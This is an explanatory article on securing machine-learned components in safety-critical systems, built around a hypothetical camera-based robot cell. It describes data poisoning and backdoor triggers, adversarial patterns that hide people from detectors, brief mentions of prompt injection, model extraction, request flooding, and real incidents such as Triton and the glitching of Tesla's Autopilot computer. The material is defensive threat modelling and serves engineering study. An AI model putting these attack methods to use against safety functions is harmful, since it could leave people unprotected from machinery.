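# Security of AI Components in Safety-Critical Systems: Poisoned Training Data and Manipulated Inputs from Design to Retirement

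## Safety functions, learned components and attackers

The security of AI components in safety-critical systems is a branch of engineering that deals with deliberate attacks on the machine-learned parts of equipment that protects people. Such parts can help a car to brake, a robot to keep clear of workers or a hospital system to raise an alarm. They learn their behaviour from data, so anyone who can alter their training data or the inputs they receive in service may be able to make the protection fail when somebody needs it. Some engineers hold that nobody can claim a system is safe before showing that it is secure. Others would not let the protection of people depend on a learned component at all, and others regard ordinary computer intrusions as the more pressing problem.

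### Safety functions and integrity levels

The usual definitions come from the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to its standard IEC 61508. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. A safety function is meant to bring equipment into, or keep it in, a state that does not harm people. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly when needed. A sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety. Better insulation on the windings guards against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because nothing has to operate for it to work.

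IEC illustrates how engineers define a safety function with the example of a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. From a hazard analysis, they might conclude that the safety function is to apply a brake before the cover rises more than 5 mm and then stop the blade within a second. A risk assessment determines how reliably this function has to work, based on how severe the injury could be (an amputation or a bruise) and how often someone lifts the cover.

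In a hypothetical factory robot cell, a robot arm moves parts inside a marked area. A camera above the area sends images to a computer running a person detector, a neural network that scores how likely each region of an image is to contain a person. When a score passes a set threshold, a controller cuts the power to the arm and applies its brakes. The safety function is to stop the arm before anyone who has entered the cell can come within its reach. The detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. The controller is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as manufacturing, power and water. The cell has no fence or light curtain, either of which would be an independent safeguard, a protective device or monitor that works without relying on the learned component.

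IEC 61508 grades how dependable a safety function must be on four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the corresponding failure rates. For a function in continuous use, level 2 means between one dangerous failure in a million hours (about 114 years) and one in ten million. The same band applies to a function that is needed at least once a year, as it would be in the robot cell. A failure is dangerous if the arm keeps moving with a person inside the cell; if the arm stops for a passing shadow, the factory only loses a few seconds. The level applies to the whole function, including every component that carries it out, from the camera lens to the brakes. It also determines how strictly engineers must design, program and check the equipment. Suppose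 the risk assessment for the cell arrives at level 2.

### Random faults, design errors and attackers

Safety engineers sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time as hardware degrades, such as when a relay contact wears out or a memory chip fails. A systematic failure follows from a fixed cause, such as a mistake in the specification or a bug in the code. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the standard's definition, which says that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents can eliminate a systematic failure.

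To control random failures, engineers count how often a given type of part fails, calculate a rate for the whole function, and reduce it with duplicate parts, self-diagnosis and regular tests. If the parts in a plant fail more often than expected, Lundteigen explains, the operator can test them more often or replace them. Engineers cannot calculate such a rate for design errors. According to a note in the standard, which *Systematic and random error in systems* reproduces, the events behind these errors are too hard to predict for accurate statistics. Engineers instead rely on clear specifications, restricted programming languages and independent review, and do more of all this at the higher levels.

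Neither treatment covers an attacker, who chooses when and where the failure happens. If two cameras watch the cell, each with its own detector that misses one person in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both detectors will miss the same person only once in a million entries (0.001 × 0.001). Safety engineers know that independence can break down. Poor light, for example, may blind both cameras at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that were counted as separate. An attacker looks for such an event. If a pattern on a jacket reliably hid its wearer from both detectors, the one-in-a-million chance of a double miss would become a near certainty whenever the attacker chose to use it.

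Attacks can more reasonably be classed as design errors, although the fit is imperfect. The weakness that an attacker uses is often a fixed property of the design, and hidden behaviour planted in a model fits the definition of a systematic cause rather well. But an attacker searches for the circumstances that expose a weakness, and can search again after engineers have corrected it. An ordinary design error has no effect until circumstances happen to expose it, and it needs no further attention once corrected.

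Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message on a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again. If noise has changed a character, the two numbers will almost always differ. The checksum is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. To guard against forgery, the sender needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the forger lacks. Similarly, in the robot cell, a self-test that catches a dead camera may pass a camera whose picture somebody has replaced with yesterday's.

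IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of the standard's general requirements, contains requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis and refers engineers to separate security standards for the rest. Voting on this edition closed on 13 November 2026. Including deliberate attack in the argument that a system is safe is called security-informed safety.

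### How a learned component is built and used

A reviewer could compare the code of a hand-written person detector with its specification, but has much less to check a learned detector against. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), data specify the correct behaviour of a learned component, and this specification always has gaps because nobody can collect every possible image. Lundteigen gives this vagueness as one reason why the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI, so a strict reader of that edition would reject the robot cell.

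The life of a learned component has eight stages: requirements, data and labels, training, testing, integration, operation, updating and retirement.

Builders who follow *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), derive the requirements from possible accidents rather than from the data they already have. For the cell, the requirements cover people who crouch, carry boxes or stand half hidden behind the arm, in all of the workshop's lighting conditions. The builders then collect images, and annotators draw a box round each person and label it. Simulation can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage. A careful team also keeps a verifiable record, called provenance, of where data, labels, code or a model came from and who changed them.

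In training, software runs the labelled images through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its boxes match the annotators'. The IET describes a shortcut in which builders copy parts of a model that somebody else has already trained, add new untrained layers, and train the result on labelled images from the intended setting.

Testing needs images that were not used in training, since a model can do well on pictures it has in effect memorised and badly on new ones. Even a good test proves less than level 2 requires. Assuming a constant failure rate, an engineer would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years for one cell, to be 95% confident that such failures come less than once in a million hours. The IET therefore expects builders to add other kinds of argument, such as analysis of the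 design. These arguments and the test results go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Integration means installing the finished model on the cell's computer, connecting it to the camera and the controller, and setting the threshold at which the arm stops. A lower threshold reduces the number of people missed but causes more needless stops. In operation, the detector reads live images, which drift away from the training data as the seasons change the light or the camera degrades. To correct for this drift, the builders update the model by retraining it on newer images. The IET wants them to repeat the tests and revise the safety case before the model returns to service. Some components can also keep learning during operation.

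Retirement is easy to overlook, but the discarded computer may still hold the model and some of the recorded images. The IET gives the example of a first-version system that is offered for sale on eBay, weakening the security of every similar system still in use.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and models stay unaltered, and availability means that the system works when needed. The IET puts integrity and availability first for safety functions, whereas an office that holds customer records may well care most about confidentiality.

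In the robot cell, stealing a copy of the detector does not immediately make the arm more dangerous. But an intruder who changes the detector's parameters, or overloads the computer so that images reach the detector seconds late, can leave the arm moving while a person stands beside it.

Losing availability need not hurt anyone if the equipment has a safe state. If the controller stops the arm whenever the detector stops responding, a crude attack only interrupts production. Plenty of equipment has no such state. The IET observes that air travel would be impossible if engineers insisted on technology that is fully predictable and always fails safe. Confidentiality also matters to safety, though less directly, because an attacker with a copy of the model or its design documents can take time to search for inputs that the detector gets wrong.

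### Poisoning, manipulated input and poor data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The damage is stored in the model's parameters, so it is copied along with the model and remains after the attacker has left. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a pattern, an object or a phrase. In the IET's example, someone adds sunglasses to the training images for a face-recognition system, and the system later lets an unauthorised person wearing sunglasses into a hazardous facility. A backdoor in the robot cell's detector might make it miss only people with a certain emblem on their overalls.

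In a manipulated-input attack, the attacker alters data or a physical scene during operation to make the model err, without changing the training data. The research literature calls the attack "evasion" and the altered input an "adversarial example". The IET gives the example of stickers that cause a car's software to misread a road sign. In the cell, an attacker could aim a strong light at the camera. The detector works as before once the light is removed, whereas a poisoned detector stays poisoned until somebody repairs or replaces the model.

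Like manipulated input, a backdoor needs something in the scene, its trigger, so an accident investigator could easily mistake one attack for the other. Only the backdoor requires the attacker to have had earlier access to the training data or the model. Manipulated input exploits mistakes that the model makes even when nobody has tampered with its training.

Language models, and vision-language models that take in both images and text, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an input attack in which an attacker places text or an image where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction. This attack would not work on the robot cell's detector, which only looks for people and doesn't follow instructions. It could work on a factory assistant that reads camera images and sends commands to the controller.

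Bad data often arises without an attacker. The National Academies list gaps in the training images, missing or misplaced bounding boxes, and wrong labels. They also describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Conditions in service may also differ from those in the training data, for instance when a hospital adopts a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital with a very different mix of patients.

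An inspector cannot tell from one missing box whether the cause was carelessness or sabotage, but the pattern of errors across a whole data set can be quite different. Tired annotators miss people here and there, most often in difficult images, and checking a random sample of labels gives a fair idea of how many they missed. A poisoner can put every error where it serves the attack, for example on images with one particular emblem, and leave all other labels correct. The random sample may then contain no errors, and a detector that always fails on that emblem can still score well on ordinary test images.

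## The view that a system must be secure before it can be called safe

*Security-Informed Safety*, a conference paper by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), used this view's slogan as its subtitle, "If it's not secure, it's not safe". It explained that safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment. The two disciplines had developed separate standards and cultures. Safety engineers could assume that nobody would attack their equipment, because it used purpose-built hardware or had no connection to the outside world (an "air gap"). Bloomfield and colleagues argued that the air gap is often a myth, and that safety systems run on the same commodity hardware, network equipment and protocols as other computers.

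In 2018 the British Standards Institution published PAS 11281, a code of practice that applies the idea to connected vehicles. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has adopted the slogan too. Its *Security-informed safety* collects guidance on the method, and the NPSA also offers a code of practice for the railways.

### How an attacker changes a safety case

The method starts from an existing safety case, which sets out claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. For each claim, engineers ask how an attacker could undermine it. They may then need to reword the claim, strengthen the argument, or demand better evidence. The hazards stay the same, but an accident may be more likely than engineers first estimated, because they assumed that nobody was trying to cause one.

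Bloomfield and colleagues outline a case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The main claim is that the pump, once in use, delivers its service acceptably. This divides into the claims that the pump works properly at the start and that it will continue to do so. The first depends on several smaller claims: somebody evaluated a sample pump and found it good, the supplier delivered one equivalent to the sample, the hospital configured it correctly, and the staff know how to use it.

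Once engineers consider attack, the safety case has to state who might attack the pump and with what resources, which safety cases often omit. The supplier still claims that the delivered pump matches the sample, but now has to rule out sabotage as well as mix-ups. Safety standards already require builders to show that their development tools are trustworthy. Builders must now also consider whether somebody has rigged a tool to insert malicious code or hide the faults it finds. The claim that the pump will stay safe also becomes harder to support. A conventional case considers failing parts and a changing environment, but attackers also improve, so the owner may have to replace working equipment whose defences have become too weak.

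In the robot cell, the claim about equivalence would cover the detector's parameters, which must be the ones the builders tested. The claim about the future would cover every retraining. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a significant portion of a safety case has to address security explicitly, and that this sometimes requires substantial design changes.

### The argument and how far it reaches

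Every safety case depends on assumptions about how parts behave and which of them fail independently. An attacker can make those assumptions false, so a safety case that ignores attacks is incomplete.

In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) write that a conventional calculation of failure rates assumes that the system does not materially change over time, that its components fail independently, at random and in ways engineers broadly understand, and that the people who work with it are honest and well-intentioned. A single attack can violate all of these assumptions, for instance when an intruder commands pumps to set up oscillations and makes the sensors misread at the same time.

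This argument supports a weaker claim than the slogan. A robot cell with an unlocked controller might run for twenty years without hurting anyone because nobody attacks it, but its builders still could not justify calling it safe. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, make this more careful claim when they describe a safety case without security as "incomplete and unconvincing". The IET makes it too in its guidance on AI, which states that a system "cannot be guaranteed to be safe if it is not secure". The IET calls security in every phase of a system's life, from design to disposal, a basic prerequisite for demonstrating safety. This version of the view is hard to dispute, and the disagreement is over how much work it takes to complete the safety case.

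### What learning adds

Engineers can protect a hand-written program by controlling who changes its code and settings, but these controls are not enough for a learned component. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, explains that an attacker who can manipulate a model's data can also manipulate its decision logic.

If the computer in the robot cell compares only the detector's program with an approved copy at each start, an intruder can change the parameters and the check will still pass. The builders can extend the check to the parameters, but if somebody poisoned the training images, the approved parameters are already harmful, and the check shows only that they have not changed. The builders therefore have to protect the training data too. The NSA recommends digitally signing the original data and each later revision.

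The IET also points out that a learned algorithm has no traceable link from safety requirements to code that a reviewer could check for tampering. In conventional work, engineers derive each requirement from a way the equipment could become dangerous, and trace it down to the code.

In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher tried the method on a research vehicle that used learned components to detect objects. They carried out a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if the data on each connection in a design were missing or wrong, and they included malicious acts among the possible causes. They assumed an expert attacker, since anyone can buy a production vehicle and practise on it.

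The team found credible threats to the learned components if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs, and recommended checking that the camera feed was live and the picture was good enough. Other parts were vulnerable too. False data sent to the planner, which sets the target speed, could make the vehicle hit obstacles that its sensors had already detected. The developers had not followed any automotive standard, so a production car might well be less exposed.

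### Triton

For some years the argument had no public example of an attack on a safety system, until one occurred in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex. The plant had a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down in an emergency.

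According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the plant's office and industrial networks until they reached this system. They installed malware, now called Triton, on Schneider Electric safety controllers. It altered the controllers' built-in software in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control. The controllers monitored tasks such as burner management and sulphur recovery. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* says a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

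The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal. The department charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, but no court has tested the charges. Bugs in the malware prevented this outcome. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and investigators then discovered the intrusion. The department reports two emergency shutdowns in total.

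StJohn-Green and Wetherill argued that Triton showed that safety arguments fail without security measures, and complained that industry had still not fully appreciated this message after more than five years. The main safety standard for process plants had called for a security assessment since 2016. After the attack, Schneider Electric released corrected controller software, and at least one vendor advised its customers not to leave the safety system permanently connected to the control network. The FBI now recommends isolated networks, locked cabinets and an alarm whenever somebody turns a controller's key switch to the programming position.

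Triton is strong evidence that a capable attacker will target the protective function. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the safety controllers contained no learned component and the attackers relied on an ordinary intrusion. The controllers' internal checks also worked, but only against faulty malware.

### When security gets in the way of safety

A secure system can still be dangerous, as the IET itself warns. Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* describes an iPhone app that controlled insulin pumps. The app kept crashing and the phone kept restarting it, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pumps' batteries until the pumps stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April 2024, 224 injuries had been reported, although the vendor had carried out security testing. The case suggests that a company can put a lot of effort into security and still overlook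 a simple fault that hurts people. This is consistent with the view, which holds that security is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

A more awkward objection is that security measures can cause harm. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes how designers protecting a communication link may choose encryption that slows the system, give operators extra work, or set access rules that shut out people who need to get in. On the railways, shutting down a service that is under attack may also deprive signallers and drivers of safety-critical information, and their workarounds can lead to mistakes.

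Suppose new security software in the robot cell delays each image by half a second. Somebody walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second will be 0.8 metres closer when the arm begins to stop. If the builders didn't allow for this delay when they sized the marked area, the arm may hit that person. Or suppose the arm has pinned a worker, and a colleague cannot release the brakes without a password that only the day shift knows.

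StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that some common office security controls add delays that industrial equipment cannot tolerate. US agencies made a similar point in April 2026. Their guidance rules out applying office methods directly to plants because of old equipment and strict availability requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*. Forcing a restart to install a security update could also cause harm where equipment has no safe state. The restarts in the insulin case illustrate the danger, although they had nothing to do with security. Neither Dstl nor StJohn-Green and Wetherill count accidents caused by security controls, so it is unclear how often such conflicts hurt anyone.

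Safety measures can in turn weaken security. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that engineers design many rail systems and power plants to stop when something fails, which makes it relatively easy for an attacker to put them out of service. Stopping can also create a hazard, for example if an attacker triggered the research vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

### How much security is enough

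Builders who must reach safety integrity level 2 know what failure rate to aim for. Requiring a system to be secure first gives them no comparable target, and engineers disagree about whether deliberate attack can be expressed as a rate. A fault tree shows the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Its security counterpart is an attack tree, but StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that nobody can show an attack tree to be complete, because it includes only the attacks that the people who drew it knew about or could imagine. Vendors also tend to keep flaws secret until they have a remedy, and a newly discovered flaw can suddenly invalidate an assessment.

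In British safety practice, engineers should reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Bloomfield and colleagues concede that demonstrating this for security risks will be "problematical". If a system had to be secure against every attacker before it could be called safe, no system could be called safe.

Defenders of the view can answer that security has to be good enough for a stated purpose. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, which brings together engineers from several industries, says that a system must be secure so that it can carry out its safety function. The robot cell's safety case would then not need to cover the factory's payroll, unless an intruder could use the payroll computer to reach the cell. Bloomfield and colleagues also want builders to state which attackers they have designed for, and to plan how to recover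 from attacks beyond that. This makes the stopping point visible but not objective, because builders can make the safety case easier to write by assuming only weak attackers.

The method can also show that a feared attack is unrealistic. In 2013 a speaker at a security conference used a flight simulator to argue that an attacker could hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield say that a proper analysis would compare the simulator with the certified flight systems and show that the attack would not work on them.

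The usual way to handle conflicts between the two disciplines is to have safety and security engineers work together from the start. They can then notice the half-second delay before the factory installs the software. Netkachova and Bloomfield add that customers do not want to pay twice for assurance, or to discover a conflict so late that they must redesign the system.

The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework for arguing safety and security together throughout a system's life. It builds on the principles in an earlier IET code of practice and is meant to fill a gap in guidance on how to structure the combined argument. But when the club published it, its working group was still developing advice on how to trade a safety risk against a security risk. That leaves these decisions to the engineers on each project, who may have to accept more of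 one risk to reduce the other.

Dstl has tested joint analysis on a small scale. It hired a supplier to extend an open-source tool so that security, safety and human-factors specialists could work on the same model. The supplier then spent about a week on a trial case, a software plug-in for tracking deliveries by a military drone. The trial produced 57 requirements, eight of them for security. Dstl compared these with considerations it had noted beforehand and found that the requirements covered all the considerations on organisation, half of those on training and none on concepts and doctrine.

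Although the task was only to specify the plug-in, many of the requirements also concerned the wider system, such as the drone's defence against false GPS signals. Dstl sensibly recommends passing these on to whoever is responsible for that system. They also show how quickly a security analysis spreads beyond the component that prompted it.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill suspect that no amount of analysis will be enough for some technology. Assurance methods lag behind technology, so the two argue that some advanced technology may not belong in systems that protect people, and that engineers have an ethical duty to say when they cannot assure a design.

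## The threats at each stage from design to retirement

A safety case that takes attack into account has to state who might attack the system, and where. The IET considers what could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability at each stage of a system's life. The risks it lists range from tampered hardware and reused data to defaced road signs and requests that use up a computer's time.

Other organisations divide the AI life cycle differently. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, international frameworks have no consistent view of it. They differ most about the end. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), an early overview from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has twelve phases but none for retirement. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute,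 has nine stages and stops at updates. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from an American research organisation, has four stages and treats decommissioning as a task within design and operation. The UK government added a principle on end of life only after consulting on its code. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, now makes end of life a separate phase.

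ETSI's problem statement lists only "generic issues" for the design stage because it leaves out challenges common to all hardware and software, such as a leaked specification. That scope is sensible for identifying what is new about machine learning, but a safety engineer has to account for every way a person could go undetected. The table therefore also includes ordinary threats. It follows the robot cell through all eight stages, with two rows for operation.

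| Stage | What is worth attacking | Who could reach it | Effect on the safety function | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The specification and the list of known weaknesses | Staff, contractors, intruders in the office network | An attacker reads that the detector often misses people in dim light, and switches off a lamp | Restrict access and review documents before release |
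| Data and labels | Images and the boxes drawn on them | Annotators, anyone who can write to the storage | Somebody deletes the boxes round people with one emblem, and the detector learns to ignore them | Sign every version and record who changed it |
| Training | A reused model | Its supplier, or an intruder at the supplier | The builders start from a model with a backdoor, and the detector misses anyone who wears the trigger | Use known suppliers and check that the file is the one they released |
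| Testing | Test images and results | Testers, anyone with access to their computer | Somebody removes the difficult images, and a detector that misses crouching people passes | Have an independent team hold the images and run the test |
| Integration | The threshold and the wiring between camera, computer and controller | Installers, maintenance contractors | Somebody raises the threshold, and a worker half hidden behind the arm no longer stops it | Require two people to approve a change |
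| Operation: the scene | The camera's view | Anyone in the workshop | A worker's jacket has a pattern that confuses the detector | Add a check that does not use the camera |
| Operation: the computer | Processing time | Any device that can send it images | A flood of requests delays the result until a worker has reached the arm | Refuse other devices' images and stop the arm when results are late |
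| Updating | New images and the update file | Remote maintenance staff, anyone who can supply images | A bad update replaces the detector with one that misses people | Test each update as a new model and keep the old one |
| Retirement | The stored model, images and keys | Scrap dealers, online buyers | A buyer studies the old unit and finds a pattern that hides people from every identical detector | Erase or destroy the storage and revoke the keys |

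The success of data poisoning depends partly on how much of the training data the attacker controls. Developers who reuse a model inherit anything its supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, has put into it. A jacket that hides its wearer from a detector in single photographs may still fail against a camera that films the person walking. Retraining can make a model lose correct behaviour, so *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, treats a retrained model as a new one.

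Each row shows the stage at which the attacker acts, which may be years before anyone gets hurt. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that predict the results of their actions, and divides the life of a backdoor into implantation, dormancy, activation, expression and reinforcement. During reinforcement, the robot stores the outcome of the attack as legitimate experience. Something similar could happen in the cell if the builders retrained the detector on live images that it had labelled itself. A person it had missed would be labelled as empty floor in the new training data.

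### A threat model for the robot cell

Threat modelling means working out in advance what attackers could do to a system and how to respond. The NCSC suggests starting from the failure, by asking what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose and how the builders would find out, since they cannot rely on the model's output to reveal the problem. The robot cell has no fence or light curtain, so if any attack stopped the detector from detecting people, the arm would keep moving with a person inside, and probably nobody would notice the failure until the arm hit someone.

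The builders then work forward from possible attacks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, use a checklist called STRIDE and try out their framework on a pedestrian detector, a close relative of the one in the cell. The name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat, which would look like this in the cell:

- Spoofing: a device poses as the camera and sends pictures of an empty floor.
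- Tampering: an intruder changes the detector's parameters or its threshold.
- Repudiation: an annotator deletes boxes and later denies it, and nobody can prove otherwise because all the annotators share one account.
- Information disclosure: a contractor loses a laptop with the test report on it.
- Denial of service: a flood of requests delays the detector's results.
- Elevation of privilege: somebody whose account only shows production figures gains the right to change safety settings.

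The builders estimate the access and skill each threat requires. The annotator may not know which factory will use the detector. A maintenance contractor can raise the threshold in a minute without knowing anything about neural networks, so in this cell the threshold deserves attention before the more sophisticated attacks.

ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to repeat the threat modelling whenever they introduce or change a setting. They also have to manage the risk from functions the system doesn't need. If the cell's detector could also recognise faces, for example, the builders would do better to remove that ability than to defend it. If the developers cannot resolve a threat, they have to tell the operators, who can then include it in their own threat model.

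The standard lists three attacks specific to AI that a threat model should cover: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. Membership inference lets an attacker determine whether a particular record was in that data. Both mainly threaten privacy and would matter more to a hospital than to the robot cell. A team that relied only on this list would miss manipulated inputs such as the confusing jacket, although the standard requires elsewhere that systems withstand them.

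### What leaked design documents give away

An attack often begins with reconnaissance, and design documents can save the attacker much of that work. The IET wants builders to protect the training methods, data sets, inputs, parameters and any rules the system follows. In the robot cell, the requirements show which situations the builders considered. A description of the training images shows what they left out, perhaps people lying on the floor. The test report may state exactly when the detector fails.

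An attacker who has this report needs no skill in machine learning. Suppose the detector misses one person in 50 in dim light and one in 10,000 in good light, and 1% of entries happen in dim light. Overall, it misses about three people in 10,000. If the attacker switches off a lamp, the rate rises to one in 50, 67 times as high.

Builders also give information away voluntarily. The NCSC gives the example of a company that discloses that it adapted a freely available model. An attacker can download the same parent model and develop an attack on a surrogate, a stand-in for the company's version. The NCSC therefore recommends reviewing marketing material, privacy policies and research papers before publishing them. It also admits that details of many models in service may already be public, since much of the field grew out of academic research.

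Secrecy can conflict with safety. Workers in the cell need to know that the detector may miss somebody lying on the floor. ETSI's standard requires operators to tell users about a system's limitations and potential failure modes. The IET wants details of the specification and performance to be strictly confidential, if necessary under non-disclosure agreements, but it also suggests a safety manual that explains the constraints on use. The manual could warn about people on the floor without including test images or exact light levels. But any warning clear enough for a worker will also help an attacker, so keeping the weakness secret is a poor substitute for fixing it.

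### How a stolen copy helps an attacker

An attacker with a copy of the detector can develop a jacket that prevents the detector from recognizing its wearer without testing it in the robot cell. The copy returns a score for each attempt, and because the attacker has its parameters, software can calculate which changes to the pattern would lower the score fastest. The attacker can make thousands of attempts at home and bring only the finished jacket to the factory. Without a copy, the attacker would have to try on each version in front of the camera and colleagues, and the robot arm would stop at every failed attempt.

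The most direct way to get a copy is to steal the file from the builders' computers, a backup or the cell. An attacker who cannot reach the file may still be able to send the detector many images, record its answers, and train another model to imitate it, which is called model extraction. ETSI's problem statement calls an attack a "zero knowledge attack" if the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a "full knowledge attack" if the attacker also knows the internal design. Extraction gives a zero knowledge attacker some of the advantages of a full knowledge attacker.

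The NCSC cites a real case in which researchers used publicly available information to get past Proofpoint's email filter. They built a copy of the filter's scoring model and used it to work out which emails would get through. The robot cell is a harder target, because a copy never matches the original exactly and a printed jacket looks different in the workshop than on a screen. The attacker may still need some trials on site, though far fewer than without the copy.

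The cell may also reveal more than it needs to. If a maintenance screen shows the score beside each person, an attacker can try on different clothes and see the score drop from 0.97 to 0.70, long before the detector misses anyone. If the screen shows only a box, the attacker learns nothing until the box disappears. The NCSC recommends giving each user only as much detail as the job requires, so a service engineer might see scores that an operator does not. It adds that some attacks work without scores but are technically harder. ETSI's standard gives request rate limits as an example of how to hinder copying over a network. These measures don't stop an attacker who already has the file.

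Encrypting the model file helps, but the computer has to decrypt the model to run it. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues attacked the computer behind Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla sends the model's parameters to the car in encrypted form, and the computer decrypts them only inside protected memory. The researchers briefly disturbed the power supply of a security processor and got past its checks in 292 of 60,083 attempts. At more than 33 attempts a second, that is one success about every six seconds, although they measured this on a single chip. They could then extract the key that protects the parameters, but the chip's root keys seemed to be safe.

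Kühnapfel and colleagues conclude that the method threatens Tesla's parameters and lets outsiders search the system for weaknesses, including those that manipulated inputs could exploit. They did not prepare such an input. Their result shows that a determined attacker with physical access can get at a well-protected model, but getting at the model is only the first half of the attack on the robot cell.

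### Flooding the detector with requests

Neural networks usually need a lot of computation for each decision, so a fairly small number of extra requests can overload them. The IET warns about ordinary denial-of-service attacks and about "greedy" operations, which are frequent, slow or heavy on resources.

Suppose the computer in the robot cell needs 50 milliseconds for each image, so it can process 20 a second, and the camera sends ten. If another machine on the factory network starts sending it 15 more images a second, the queue grows by five every second. After ten seconds, a new image from the camera has to wait behind 50 others, which takes two and a half seconds. The detector still locates people correctly in each image, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves four metres during the wait.

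A controller that only checks whether the detector is responding would not detect the delay, because answers keep arriving. The controller must also check how old each picture is and stop the arm if the delay exceeds a limit. That check requires a trustworthy clock. The IET points out that if somebody can change a system's date, time or position data without authorisation, the system may put data in the wrong order or fail to detect tampering.

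The NCSC mentions slowing down users who send unusually many requests, which suits an online service with thousands of customers. The robot cell has one camera, so its builders can connect it directly to the computer and have the computer refuse images from any other source.

With these controls in place, a flood that gets through only stops the arm, but that may be enough for the attacker. If the arm stops thirty times in a shift for no visible reason, staff may raise the threshold or bypass the detector to keep production going. The attacker would then have disabled the safety function without deceiving the detector.

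### What old units reveal

A discarded unit may still hold the keys and passwords it used to connect to other computers, as well as the model and recorded images. Even after the owner deletes the recordings, the model can reveal something about them. The NCSC regards a trained model as a representation of its training data and wants owners to dispose of it as they would the data.

The parameters are the main danger to other users, because units of the same version normally share them. The buyer of one old robot-cell computer can study the detector for months, and a pattern that defeats it will probably defeat the same version in every other factory. The IET notes that newer versions that share parts of the design may be at risk too. Keys can be less of a problem if every unit has its own, because the vendor can revoke the one that leaked. A leaked key that all units share would expose the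 whole fleet.

Researchers have recovered a lot of data from scrapped vehicles. Quarkslab's *Tearing down a car telematic unit and finding an accident on Facebook* describes a second-hand unit that had connected a BYD Seal, a Chinese electric car, to the mobile network. According to iTnews' *Dead cars tell tales by storing data that's never wiped*, the unit came from a Polish salvage yard through an online marketplace. Quarkslab's researchers removed the memory chip and found Wi-Fi credentials in plain text, a scrambled copy of the administrator's password, and logs of the car's positions from a factory in China, through its years in Britain, to its dismantling in Poland. A cluster of positions led them to a Facebook post about an accident.

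The BYD unit is evidence of careless disposal, not model theft. Tesla's Autopilot computer is a closer parallel to the robot cell. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) summarises an earlier talk by the Berlin researchers, who extracted program code, user data and a key unique to the unit. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that they bought a circuit board from a local scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools. They also reconstructed videos of the previous owner's journeys.

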